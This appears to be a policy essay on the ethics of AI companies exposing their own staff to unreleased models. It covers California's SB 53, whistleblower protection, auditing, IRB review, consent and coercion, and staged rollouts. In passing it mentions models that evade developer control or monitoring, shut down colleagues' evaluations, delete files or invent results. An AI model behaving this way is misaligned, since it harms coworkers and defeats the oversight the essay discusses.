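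A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must follow its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't.

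The act requires a public report when a company deploys a new model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. Use by staff doesn't trigger the report, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. For internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The act doesn't give staff who use the model a right to see these assessments. Some proposals for internal-deployment reports would go further than the act.

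The act also sets a very high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Neither the model that shut down other people's evaluations at Anthropic nor one that leaves twenty employees anxious and sleepless comes close to this threshold.

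Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm, but one kind that requires no injury could easily arise during staff use. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use.

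*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. So California lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is a sensible way to learn about catastrophic risks, but it produces hardly any evidence about milder harms to staff, because companies don't have to report them.

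### Who can speak up safely

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. If a covered employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses.

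But a covered employee is only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that this excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and most other staff. The chief scientist from the previous section is probably covered, but the junior engineer who uses the model for ordinary coding probably isn't. The contractor hired to attack it definitely isn't, although contractors may see its worst behaviour first. Amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

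Luskin also objects that employees shouldn't have to wait for deaths or other dramatic harm before they can safely raise concerns. This is a little too harsh on the act, which protects reports of a danger that hasn't yet done any damage and lets covered employees report a broken rule without showing any danger. Luskin's objection to the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is stronger, because an employee would struggle to tell from one strange session with a model whether a risk meets it. The US Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing, has no monetary threshold. A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025 would cover contractors and former employees, and would require only that they act in good faith.

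Employees outside SB 53's definition keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, and Luskin thinks they may also be able to sue if a company fires them in violation of public policy. Still, an engineer shouldn't need a lawyer to know whether they can safely report that a model is encouraging a colleague's delusions. A company could solve much of this problem cheaply by opening the anonymous channel to everyone who works with the model, including contractors, and accepting reports of ordinary harm.

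### The deadlines for auditors

Six companies have promised the federal government more checks. President Trump and technology executives agreed a safety accord on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and lists independent audits among its terms. On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, all six promised to set up in-house teams to oversee model safety and to engage outside auditors by 31 December. They are also due to announce by then how they will introduce technical controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an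 independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. If they work, they could protect colleagues whose evaluations a model might stop and outsiders whose websites it might reach. But an auditor could do everything the published commitments describe without asking whether an engineer was free to refuse to work with the model, or how a month of conversation with it affected them.

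California may go further. In November 2026 a group of experts and state officials recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such a requirement could put an outside check before the first staff exposure, which no current commitment clearly does. The recommendations are not law, but the governor has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

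### Asking for review anyway

A company can consult an IRB even if it has no duty to. It doesn't need to set up its own, because the Common Rule lets an institution rely on a board run by someone else under a written agreement. The board would check that the company had reduced the risks to staff as far as a sound design allows, that the remaining risks were reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, and that the choice of subjects was fair. It could also send someone to watch how the company asks for consent. An observer would notice, for example, if a manager said participation was optional and then read out the names of everyone who had already signed up.

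The main objection is that IRBs are slow and meddlesome. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) argues that the harm US boards now do to science far outweighs the protection they provide. In 2006 Morris asked an Indiana University board for permission to be a subject in his own brain-scanning study, hoping that his students could watch. Approval came after the semester had ended, partly because a reviewer asked, "How will the investigator consent himself?" In another case, researchers wanted to test the nerves of students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip. The students would be on campus only briefly, and the researchers never received approval.

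Morris and colleagues also describe an experiment in which mock boards judged invented research proposals. As the researchers included fewer unethical proposals, the reviewers kept rejecting about the same share, apparently by broadening their idea of what was unethical. If real boards do this, a company with a good record might find its reviewers objecting to increasingly minor problems.

These complaints deserve to be taken seriously, but they come from investigators describing their own bad experiences, and such cases can't show how often boards prevent harm. The most persuasive examples also involve people like Morris, who designed the study and knew its risks at least as well as the board did. An engineer trying an unreleased model is in a much weaker position. Morris and colleagues support human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and report that more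 than 15,000 people took part between 1980 and 2021 without a recorded death. But the open letter they quote in favour of such trials for COVID-19 asked for a robust consent process with several tests of comprehension, and few people take even one such test before their coding tool changes.

Morris and colleagues would keep IRBs but have them follow ten principles, which they call the Mudd Code. These include decisions within three weeks, named reviewers, public deliberations and greater deference to subjects' informed wishes. They would also add a member to argue for the value of the research. Even three weeks would be very long for an AI company, given that Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours. A company also couldn't discuss an unreleased model in public, but it could easily copy the requirements to name reviewers and give reasons for decisions.

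Another of their principles, which treats a risk as effectively nonexistent if it is no greater than the risks participants run in daily life, would work badly here. The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk rests on a similar comparison. But an AI company can change its employees' daily life. After employees have spent a year working with unreleased agents that sometimes delete files or invent results, another such agent looks normal to them, and a reviewer could approve it because the risk had not increased. A better comparison would be with the tools the same employees would use if the company waited for the public release.

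The Common Rule partly solves the problem of speed. The board's chair or an experienced member can alone review minor changes to approved research and some kinds of study that pose no more than minimal risk. That reviewer can approve a proposal, but only the full board can reject it. A company could get a full review of its general plan for exposing staff, then use the faster review for each routine new version of the system. A version with much wider permissions, or one trained to be more persuasive, should go back to the full board.

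The product check probably doesn't justify the delay of a full review. The persuasion trial should have one, because the company would be studying its own employees' minds and publishing the results. Ordinary internal use is harder to decide, because it isn't a study and an IRB may not know how to review it. But it involves the most people for the longest time, so at least the general plan should go to an independent reviewer.

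An IRB also can't replace a security review. Its main job is to protect the subjects, not the owner of a website that an agent might take over, and its members may know little about AI. They can invite an expert to advise them, but the expert can't vote. The Common Rule requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but such a report would come only after the agent had reached the website.

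### What a reviewer inside the company cannot do

An inside reviewer can read the test results, talk to the people who trained the model and answer the same afternoon, without negotiating a confidentiality agreement. An inside review is enough for many small decisions.

Reviewers who work for the company can't be independent. An IRB must have at least one member who has no affiliation with the institution and no immediate family there. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information. A reviewer who holds company shares stands to gain from an early release, and very often so does everyone else at the company. Even conscientious reviewers have to disappoint colleagues, and perhaps the executive who sets their pay, when they object to a project.

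An inside reviewer also can't easily reassure staff. An engineer who has been upset by the model, or pressed by a manager to use it, may not want to tell another employee, even one who sincerely promises to keep it private. Outsiders who rely on the company's evidence can't tell whether a reviewer approved the work honestly or because approval suited the company.

Hiring outside reviewers helps, but the company still chooses and pays them, and few people are qualified. Of the thirteen people who wrote the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the companies' confidential summaries. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. Such moves are natural in a young field and may spread useful knowledge, but a company should ask its reviewers about past and likely future employers as well as current ones.

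Internal reviewers may have used the model themselves. If a company asks its safety team, after two months of internal use, whether a persuasive model has distorted anyone's judgement, the team has probably been talking to it throughout that time too. At least one reviewer should never have used the model.

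## Recruiting staff and asking for consent

An independent reviewer can find a staff trial reasonable without knowing whether the people who joined it felt able to refuse. Suppose a team lead asks in a meeting who would like to try an unreleased assistant for two weeks. The lead says it's optional and means it, and everybody agrees to take part. But the lead also writes the team's performance reviews, and at least one person may have agreed because of that.

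### Where coercion begins

Many bioethicists rely on a two-part test for coercion from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) quotes a version that he wrote with Franklin Miller. For coercion to invalidate someone's consent, the person asking must propose to violate their rights, or to break an obligation to them, if they refuse. The person being asked must also have no reasonable alternative but to accept. A robber who demands "your money or your life" meets both conditions. A surgeon who tells a patient with appendicitis that the patient will probably die without an operation meets only the second, because the surgeon isn't threatening to take away anything that the patient has a right to.

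Threatening to give an engineer a worse review for refusing a trial meets the first condition, since the company owes the engineer an honest review. Whether the engineer has a reasonable alternative depends on their circumstances. Someone with savings and other job offers could leave, although having to change jobs to avoid an experiment is hardly reasonable. Someone whose work visa depends on the job might have to leave the country.

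Promotions are harder to judge, because an employee may have no right to one. In *Payment in challenge studies*, Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020) give a simpler version of Wertheimer's test, in which a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be. Threatening an engineer with the loss of a promotion they were about to get could be coercion under that version, but might not be under the version about rights. A company can remove most of this uncertainty by promising in writing that refusing won't affect anyone's job. The promise creates an obligation to staff, so a manager who threatens someone's job or promotion for refusing is threatening to break it.

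Millum and Garnett think people can also be coerced without being threatened. In what they call coercion as subjection, a person does something only because the alternative is unacceptably bad, and someone else has arranged this for purposes the person doesn't share. For example, a starving person might accept dangerous, degrading work for food. The consent may be valid, but the loss of freedom is a harm that counts against the arrangement.

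Few AI engineers are in that position, because someone with an acceptable salary can usually turn an offer down. The idea is still useful for thinking about loyalty. An engineer who truly shares the company's reasons for a trial is also serving their own purpose. But an engineer who joined to make AI safer may not share the company's wish to release a model before a competitor does, so recruiters should mention both reasons.

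The lead on Monday morning passes all these tests. There was no threat, and officially everyone was free to refuse.

### Agreeing out of deference

In *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, Kipnis, a philosopher who has served on an IRB, calls research subjects vulnerable when something about their situation casts doubt on their consent. An employee may be vulnerable because they answer to someone who has an interest in their taking part. They may also be vulnerable if a habit of deferring to others hides their reluctance. An organisation chart won't show all of this deference, because people also defer to friends and equals. Kipnis gives the example of being urged, in front of friends and colleagues, to stand up for a popular charitable project.

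A lead at an AI company has authority over more than promotions. In guidance on studies of its own staff, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2016) warned that employees might fear for their resources, support, performance evaluation and place on the team. For an AI researcher, resources include computing time, which a lead can quietly give to someone else.

Equity makes it harder for employees to refuse. They often receive their shares over several years, so someone who falls out with a manager and leaves early can lose a lot of money. A successful release may also make everybody's shares more valuable, so a colleague who won't help test the model can seem to be holding it up. An employee on a visa has even more reason to stay on good terms with the company, whether or not anyone has mentioned their immigration status.

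Loyalty to the mission can pressure staff to agree even when they don't fear punishment. People who joined because they believe careful testing could prevent a disaster may feel that refusing to test lets everyone down. In an office where the new model is the main topic at lunch, colleagues also soon notice who isn't using it.

There is little published evidence on how often these pressures change what staff at AI companies agree to. Many would probably volunteer gladly without them, but the lead can't tell which ones just from seeing who volunteers.

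Rushing the decision makes this worse. Kipnis interviewed patients and clinicians from an early trial of a treatment for preterm labour. The trial was complicated, and women had to decide in the middle of a crisis whether to join. An engineer asked to consent in a meeting is under far less strain, but there is seldom a good reason to demand an answer before the meeting ends.

### The eggs from Hwang's laboratory

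The South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk became a national hero after claiming in 2004 that his team had cloned human embryos and extracted stem cells from them. He had fabricated the results, but the work used many real human eggs. *Recruitment of Egg Donors by South Korean Stem Cell Researchers* (Peterson, 2009) describes how donors have hormone injections before a doctor draws the eggs out of their ovaries with a long needle. About 10% of American women who had this procedure for fertility treatment developed ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, which in severe cases can lead to blood clots or kidney failure.

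Two junior scientists on Hwang's team donated their own eggs. China Daily's *South Korean cloning pioneer sorry for ethics lapse* (2005) reported that South Korea's Health Ministry said in November 2005 that nobody had "coerced or coaxed" them and that the donations broke no ethics guidelines. Hwang said he had tried to dissuade his staff from donating.

The ministry's verdict stood for only a few months. AsiaNews' *The Hwang case, researcher did not give eggs freely* reported that the National Bioethics Committee had found that Hwang handed out consent letters to his researchers, and that a junior researcher had signed under compulsion in his presence. According to The Independent's *Scientist's stem cell claims fake* (2006), one of the two donors told a university panel that Hwang had accompanied her to the clinic. The committee classed both donors separately, as researchers whom Hwang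 had coerced. Clay's *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005* says that Hwang had persuaded eight more women on his team to sign forms promising eggs if necessary.

These women had formally consented, but Hwang, who needed the eggs, was also their boss. He gave out the consent forms and watched at least one being signed. Existing rules should have prevented this. Korean regulations barred junior members of a research team from donating, according to Peterson. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, required an independent doctor to take consent from anyone who depended on the researcher. Hwang later said he hadn't known about the international guideline. A hospital's review board had approved the plan for obtaining eggs, but its approval didn't prevent him from taking part in the consent process.

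This comparison is extreme, because giving eggs is far more invasive than trying an AI system and few research leaders are frauds. Still, the ministry's early verdict suggests that a company may not detect pressure by asking staff about it afterwards. Employees may well say they volunteered freely while the person who recruited them is still in charge.

### Faces, voices and tax returns at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employs people called AI tutors, who help to train its models by rating their responses, among other tasks. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal into what the company asked of them. At a meeting in April 2025, a company lawyer told tutors that xAI wanted to collect their faces and voices to make its animated avatars seem more human. xAI had already asked them to sign a form granting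 it a perpetual, worldwide licence to use their likeness. Nobody told them clearly whether they could refuse. A week later, a note informed them that such data was "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission".

About three months after the meeting, xAI launched Ani, an anime-style AI girlfriend. Some employees who had contributed were reportedly put off by how sexualised the character was. A spokesperson for xAI responded to the report, "Legacy Media Lies."

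The tutors were supplying training data, not testing a model, but a staff trial can go wrong in the same way. xAI asked for signatures before saying whether people could refuse, and employees who have to guess will often choose the answer that seems safer for their job. The note ended the uncertainty, but it also made the signatures almost worthless as evidence of consent. A company that makes something compulsory, as some do with AI tools at work, should defend it as an instruction.

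Whether xAI's demand was coercive by Wertheimer's test depends partly on what the tutors had agreed to when they took the job. Someone who knows from the start that a job involves recording their face can turn the job down. If the demand was new and tutors could have lost their jobs for refusing, it was much closer to a threat.

In 2026 xAI offered employees $420 for their own tax returns, which it wanted for training its chatbot Grok. Two months later it still hadn't paid, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). The offer itself wasn't coercion if employees could ignore it without consequences, and $420 is probably too little to distort a well-paid engineer's judgement. Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* distinguishes undue influence from an ordinary incentive, which encourages a person to do something reasonable that they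 might otherwise have skipped.

Grimwade and colleagues surveyed 264 members of the British public about studies that deliberately infect volunteers, and 72% agreed that large payments could impair participants' judgement. But 92% also agreed that payments should take account of risk, with extra compensation for actual harm. Grimwade and colleagues favour paying for risk and cite studies in which higher payments made people examine the risks more carefully.

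They also cite an argument by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel that review boards turn down unreasonably dangerous research, so money can tempt people only into research that is reasonable. This argument holds only if a competent board has reviewed the study. An AI company usually has no duty to consult one, so it has to be more careful about what it offers. A modest flat payment for people's time is probably fine, but a place on the next big project is not, because the employee's career would then depend on agreeing.

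### How NIH recruits its own staff

NIH generally lets its employees join its studies, even when they can't expect any medical benefit. NIH (2020) sets out the procedure in Policy 3014-404, and an AI company could follow most of it.

Before recruiting any staff, the investigator must write down how the study will protect them, and the review board must find these safeguards adequate. If an employee wants to join a study that offers no direct benefit and whose plan doesn't cover staff, the investigator must first change the plan and get the board's approval. Under this rule, an AI company couldn't extend a trial from its safety team to the whole engineering department without the board's approval.

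Investigators may not solicit their subordinates directly, whether in person, by individual mailings or through an email list. They may post notices, but only where the workplace allows public announcements. Interested employees can then contact the investigator, and the others don't have to tell anyone they aren't interested. An AI company could use a general announcements page, but not the team's own chat channel, which reaches only a handful of people and lets the manager see who has replied.

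Interested employees then receive a set of frequently asked questions and the rules on taking leave for a study. In its 2016 information sheet, NIH asked employees to consider whether they could report side effects without bias and whether the investigator had explained who would see their information. In an AI trial, that information would include their conversations with the model.

The policy adds rules for studies in the employee's own work unit or under one of their supervisors. The investigator must make sure the employee knows that neither taking part nor refusing will affect their job, training or position, for better or worse.

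When possible, someone who doesn't supervise the employee should ask for their consent. NIH's older guidance defined a supervisor as anyone with authority to evaluate a person's performance, assign their work, allocate resources, recommend pay rises or promotions, or hire and fire. At an AI company, that definition could include a project lead who isn't the employee's official manager.

A third party must also be present to watch, either a consent monitor from NIH's bioethics service or someone else independent of the research team. If no monitor is available, another investigator on the study may do it, preferably one from outside the employee's unit. That fallback is weak because the investigator also wants the study to succeed. A large AI company should be able to find someone in another department or pay an outsider for an afternoon.

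Under NIH's 2016 leave rules, an employee who wanted to take part in a study during working hours needed their supervisor's approval. The supervisor therefore learned who had asked to take part and, in a small team, could guess who hadn't. A company shouldn't copy this rule. It could instead give everyone a few hours a month for trials, training or volunteering, without asking which they chose.

The 2016 guidance also mentioned that NIH sometimes invites staff to help develop a procedure or laboratory test in ways that don't count as research. Its rules didn't cover this work, but it noted that many of the same ethical concerns apply. Most dogfooding also doesn't count as research but raises many of these concerns.

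### Letting insiders take part

A company could avoid putting pressure on staff by barring them from its trials. In *Employees as Research Participants*, Resnik (2016) opposes such bans because they may harm employees' welfare and restrict their freedom. Resnik would let staff take part as long as their decision to join, refuse or withdraw has no effect on hiring, promotion, performance evaluation or other benefits. Consent forms and all other messages about the study should make this clear.

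The protection for people who withdraw would matter a lot in a trial of several weeks, since someone who joined happily may change their mind once the model starts to upset them. The rule about other messages would also make it harder for a manager to send a reminder that only three people haven't signed up yet.

*Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* (Owens, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) considers whether people who work on a study should be able to enrol in it. It draws on experience from RECOVER, a US research programme on long COVID with 198 sites, many of which had enrolled their own investigators and research staff. Some local review boards had prohibited this. Owens and colleagues think that studies should normally allow it, with safeguards.

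Owens and colleagues believe that a study can usually deal with pressure by not actively recruiting insiders and by keeping anyone with authority over them out of the consent process. Junior staff might also get an independent support person to check that they really want to join. Owens and colleagues are more worried about enthusiasm, because a junior coordinator who takes consent from an overconfident senior investigator may not dare to challenge the investigator. An AI company would have the same problem if a junior employee had to explain a model's risks to the chief scientist.

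Owens and colleagues' examples, loosely based on events at RECOVER sites, also show how awkward it can be to study colleagues. One investigator learned about co-workers' medical histories while reviewing records. A coordinator worried about opening their own or a relative's file by mistake. They suggest enrolling staff at a different site where possible, or having their data handled by people who don't work with them. An AI company could ask a team in another office, or an outside firm, to read the conversation logs.

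Insiders can also spoil the data. RECOVER's coordinators know how to score the psychiatric interview that participants take, so if they enroll, they might give the answers they think their colleagues want. Owens and colleagues would limit insiders' access to their own data. In an AI trial, excluding the people who wrote the questions would be sensible.

The case for letting insiders take part is weaker at an AI company. A sick employee may benefit from joining a medical study, but an engineer loses very little by missing a two-week trial of an assistant. RECOVER was also mostly observational, and Owens and colleagues didn't collect systematic data on how its insiders fared. They expect greater risks to confidentiality and scientific integrity in smaller behavioural experiments, which many AI staff trials would resemble. A company can still admit insiders, but it should have the safeguards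 ready before anyone signs up.

### A team of twelve

Suppose the team in the Monday meeting has a lead and eleven engineers. The new assistant will read their work messages and talk with them every day for two weeks, and the company will study the conversations. When the lead asks who wants to join, eight people raise their hands. Two more follow when they see the others. The last, a junior engineer, says she'd rather not. She has been seeing a therapist and doesn't want to discuss her mood with software that her employer monitors.

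The lead and ten colleagues now know that she refused. Somebody kindly asks why, and she has to invent an excuse or tell the whole team something private. If the lead had emailed each engineer separately, her colleagues might not have found out, but the lead, who writes her review, still would have.

Now suppose the company posts a notice on a page that all 400 of its employees can see, asking for 40 volunteers. The notice explains the purpose of the trial, what the assistant will read, who will see the conversations and how to leave, and promises that choosing whether to volunteer won't affect anyone's job. Anyone interested writes to a recruiter at an outside firm. The recruiter answers their questions in private, with an observer from the same firm, and gives them two days to decide. The contract forbids the firm from telling the company who enquired.

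The junior engineer reads the notice and does nothing. She never has to refuse, because nobody has asked her personally. One of her colleagues talks to the recruiter and then decides not to take part, so only the recruiter and the observer know about the decision.

| Who learns of a refusal | Lead asks in the meeting | Lead emails each engineer | Open notice and outside recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
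| Team lead | Yes | Yes | No, unless the trial gives it away |
| Colleagues | All ten | Only if someone tells them | Only if someone tells them or the trial gives it away |
| Recruiter and observer | Not involved | Not involved | Only if the person enquired first |

The trial could reveal who joined and who didn't. If the firm told the lead that ten of the eleven engineers had joined, the ten could identify the other one just by telling each other that they had joined. The firm should therefore report only a total for the whole company. The assistant also shouldn't post in shared channels under volunteers' names, because everyone would soon see who was using it.

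If the assistant reads everything that the junior engineer's colleagues receive, it also reads what she writes to them, even though she never joined. The company would have to filter out messages from people who aren't taking part, or test the assistant on something less private.

The lead should stay out of recruitment, however friendly they are. Kipnis cites a similar recommendation from the committee that investigated human radiation experiments in the United States. The committee wanted officers kept out of sessions where researchers recruited soldiers, and an ombudsman present to stress that taking part was voluntary.

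An open notice is slower than a show of hands and may attract too few people. If only 25 volunteers come forward, the company can post the notice again or run a smaller trial, but it shouldn't send team leads to recruit the other 15.

### Is this paternalistic?

An engineer who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year might find these protections slightly insulting. They understand how the model works, could get another job, and can agree to weekend work without an observer present. Grimwade and colleagues describe a similar complaint about medical research: adults are allowed to take dangerous jobs for money, so it seems odd to protect them from their own choices only when the danger comes from a study. *Compensation for cures* doubts that experts can judge a large payment better than informed participants can.

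This is a good argument against forbidding an informed engineer to take part or limiting what the company may pay for the risk. It is much weaker against giving people a private way to refuse. NIH's procedure leaves the decision with the employee and removes only the manager's chance to influence it. Kipnis also treats vulnerability as a signal to take care, and thinks research can often go ahead with the right safeguards.

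High pay makes some kinds of pressure weaker and others stronger. An engineer with savings can more easily resist a threat, so coercion in Wertheimer's sense is probably rarer at AI companies than in most workplaces. But an engineer who is waiting for valuable shares has more to lose from a quarrel with management, and a large salary doesn't make it any easier to be the only person in the room who doesn't volunteer. Expertise helps people judge a risk only if they know about it, and working in research doesn't guarantee safety. Ellen Roche, a technician at Johns Hopkins, died in 2001 after volunteering for an asthma study there.

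The objection is right that small trials don't need an observer. For an hour's informal test, a general notice and a private way to decline are enough. An observer is worth the trouble when a trial lasts for weeks or collects intimate conversations, and a trial designed to change people's minds needs even more care over consent. The company could also offer everyone an optional support person, so that nobody has to admit to feeling vulnerable to get one.

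## Staging the first exposure and knowing when to stop

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins, died after taking part in an asthma study in 2001. Alkis Togias, who ran the study, wanted to know why a deep breath normally protects healthy airways from irritants. He planned to have ten healthy volunteers inhale hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug that blocks certain nerves, and see whether deep breaths still protected them. Roche inhaled it on 4 May and felt ill the next day. Gitlin reported in *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (2002) that she was in intensive care by 9 May. Her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June.

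A doctor had phoned Roche after finding her name on a register of people who had joined earlier studies. Roche worked for a different laboratory in the same centre, which gave her time off for the experiment, and the study paid $365. Togias wasn't her boss, so her situation was unlike that in Hwang's laboratory. But a doctor at her own workplace had still asked her personally, and her death raised questions about whether the university should recruit its employees.

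### What Hopkins could have known

Togias searched the medical literature and found four reports covering 20 people who had inhaled hexamethonium, apparently without harm. He missed papers from the 1950s and early 1960s that linked the drug to lung damage. The US Office for Human Research Protections (2001) concluded that routine database searches and recent textbooks would have revealed the danger. It also found that the review board had approved the study without seeing any data on what inhaled hexamethonium did to animals. Togias bought the chemical from a laboratory supplier, which had labelled it as not for use as a drug. The board didn't learn of this label until Roche was in hospital.

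When the FDA (2001) inspected the board, it found notes from members asking why Togias had chosen that dose, how old the chemical was and whether he needed the agency's permission to use it. Inspectors found no record that anyone had passed these questions on to him. Hopkins later explained that the board had relied on information from an experienced researcher, while Togias's lawyer argued that Togias had relied on the board to tell him whether he needed permission. According to *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001), both believed he didn't need it, partly because the study was basic physiology and not a test of a treatment. An AI company could make a similar mistake by deciding that dogfooding is ordinary work and therefore needs no safety check.

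The evidence that had reassured Togias, mainly a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco, was also worse than it looked. After Roche's death, the university announced that two volunteers in that study had fallen ill, one of them seriously, and that the researchers had never reported it. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins* reports that three of the researchers inhaled the drug first and felt fine, before two of the six volunteers became ill. If a drug harms one person in three, three people who take it will all be unharmed about 30% of the time.

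The Hopkins researchers' consent form truthfully described hexamethonium as "a medication that has been used during surgery", but it didn't mention that inhaling it was experimental or that the FDA had never approved it for that use. Relias Media's *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* reported that the doctor who led Hopkins's internal review said the form should have warned that death was possible. Time's *At Your Own Risk* quotes an outside board commissioned by the hospital, which wrote that a consent form "is not meant to reassure the subject". An AI company could mislead its staff in the same way by calling an unreleased model "the next version of the assistant you already use".

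### The first volunteer's cough

Roche was the third person to inhale the drug. The first volunteer inhaled it on 23 April and had a persistent cough from 25 April to 3 May, according to the FDA (2001), which inspected Togias's work. She was also short of breath, and her lung function fell. An infection was going round the campus, and Togias thought she had probably caught it. He also wondered whether the solution had been too acidic, so he added sodium bicarbonate to it for the next two volunteers. He did not tell the review board about the cough or the new mixture.

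A cold was a reasonable guess at the cause of the first volunteer's cough. Kolata reported in *U.S. Suspends Human Research at Johns Hopkins After a Death* (2001) that the second volunteer had taken the less acidic mixture without any ill effects, which must have made a cold seem more likely. But if Togias thought the solution might have caused the cough, he had a possible injury to report. The Office for Human Research Protections was particularly concerned that he had exposed more people before the first volunteer recovered. According to the FDA's dates, Roche inhaled the drug one day after the cough ended.

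Following the rules might not have saved Roche. Neither panel that reviewed her death thought the missing papers would have stopped the study. But a report to the board would have brought in people with less reason to blame the symptoms on a cold, and they might at least have delayed the next dose. Togias found a website linking drugs of this kind to lung damage only after Roche was in hospital.

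The study exposed people one at a time, which probably protected the seven volunteers who never inhaled the drug. But this couldn't protect Roche, because no independent reviewer examined what had happened to the first volunteer.

### An order for first exposures

The Hopkins case suggests the following order for any first exposure, including one to an AI model:

1. Search for known harms, including old and unpublished reports.
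2. Run every useful test that doesn't involve people.
3. Expose one person or a few.
4. Wait long enough for delayed effects to appear.
5. Have someone independent of the project read every report of a possible harm.
6. Widen the exposure to a larger group, then wait and review again.

For an AI company, the search should cover what happened with earlier models and competitors' models, and include asking former testers about problems they never wrote down. The 1978 volunteers' illnesses were missing from the literature, but the researchers who ran the study could have told Togias about them.

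How long to wait depends on how soon the harm would become noticeable. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026), a defence of small medical studies, notes that researchers can measure a drug's effects on blood flow in the kidney within days or weeks, while effects on scarring usually take six to twelve months. An employee may notice within an hour that a model has deleted their files, but take months to notice that they've stopped checking its work.

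Unwin and colleagues also describe a drug, bardoxolone methyl, whose developers widened its use too quickly. In mid-stage trials, it greatly improved a standard measure of kidney function in patients with diabetic kidney disease. The developers moved on to a trial of more than 2,000 people, but had to end it early because too many patients suffered heart problems. Later analysis suggested that the drug may have made the body retain fluid, which detailed studies in a few patients might have revealed. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Unwin and colleagues are arguing for more such studies. But AI companies are also tempted to expand access because one measure looks good. If the first five engineers finish their work twice as fast with a new model, the company still knows very little about how the model affects them.

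### Exposing 300 employees in stages

Suppose a company wants to give 300 employees a model that has a 5% chance of harming each of them, for example by causing weeks of poor sleep. The harm becomes visible after a week. If everyone starts on the same day, the model harms 15 people on average.

Now suppose the company starts with 5 people, waits a week, adds 30, waits another week and then adds the other 265. It stops adding people once anyone has been harmed. The chance that all of the first 5 escape harm is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The chance that all 35 people in the first two groups escape harm is about 17%.

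| People added | Chance that the company adds them | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 30 | 77% | 1.16 |
| 265 | 17% | 2.20 |
| All 300 | | 3.6 |

In the group of 30, the average number of people harmed is 30 × 0.05 × 0.77, or about 1.2. Staging the exposure prevents about three-quarters of the expected harm and delays the last group by two weeks. But the company has a one-in-six chance of seeing no harm in the first 35 people and then harming about 13 of the remaining 265. Adding a stage, with groups of 5, 15, 60 and 220, greatly reduces the average total harmed, to about 2.1 people, and adds a week of waiting.

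These figures assume that people's risks are independent and that the company notices every harm within the week and stops immediately. If staff report only half of the harms, the average for the original three groups rises from 3.6 to about 7. They may not report a harm because they're embarrassed, or because they blame a bad week on something else.

If the harm takes two weeks to appear but the company still adds a group every week, the average rises to about 12. The company adds the group of 30 before it knows how anyone fared, and adds the group of 265 knowing only how the first five people fared. The same happens if the harm appears on time but managers spend a week discussing it while the rollout continues.

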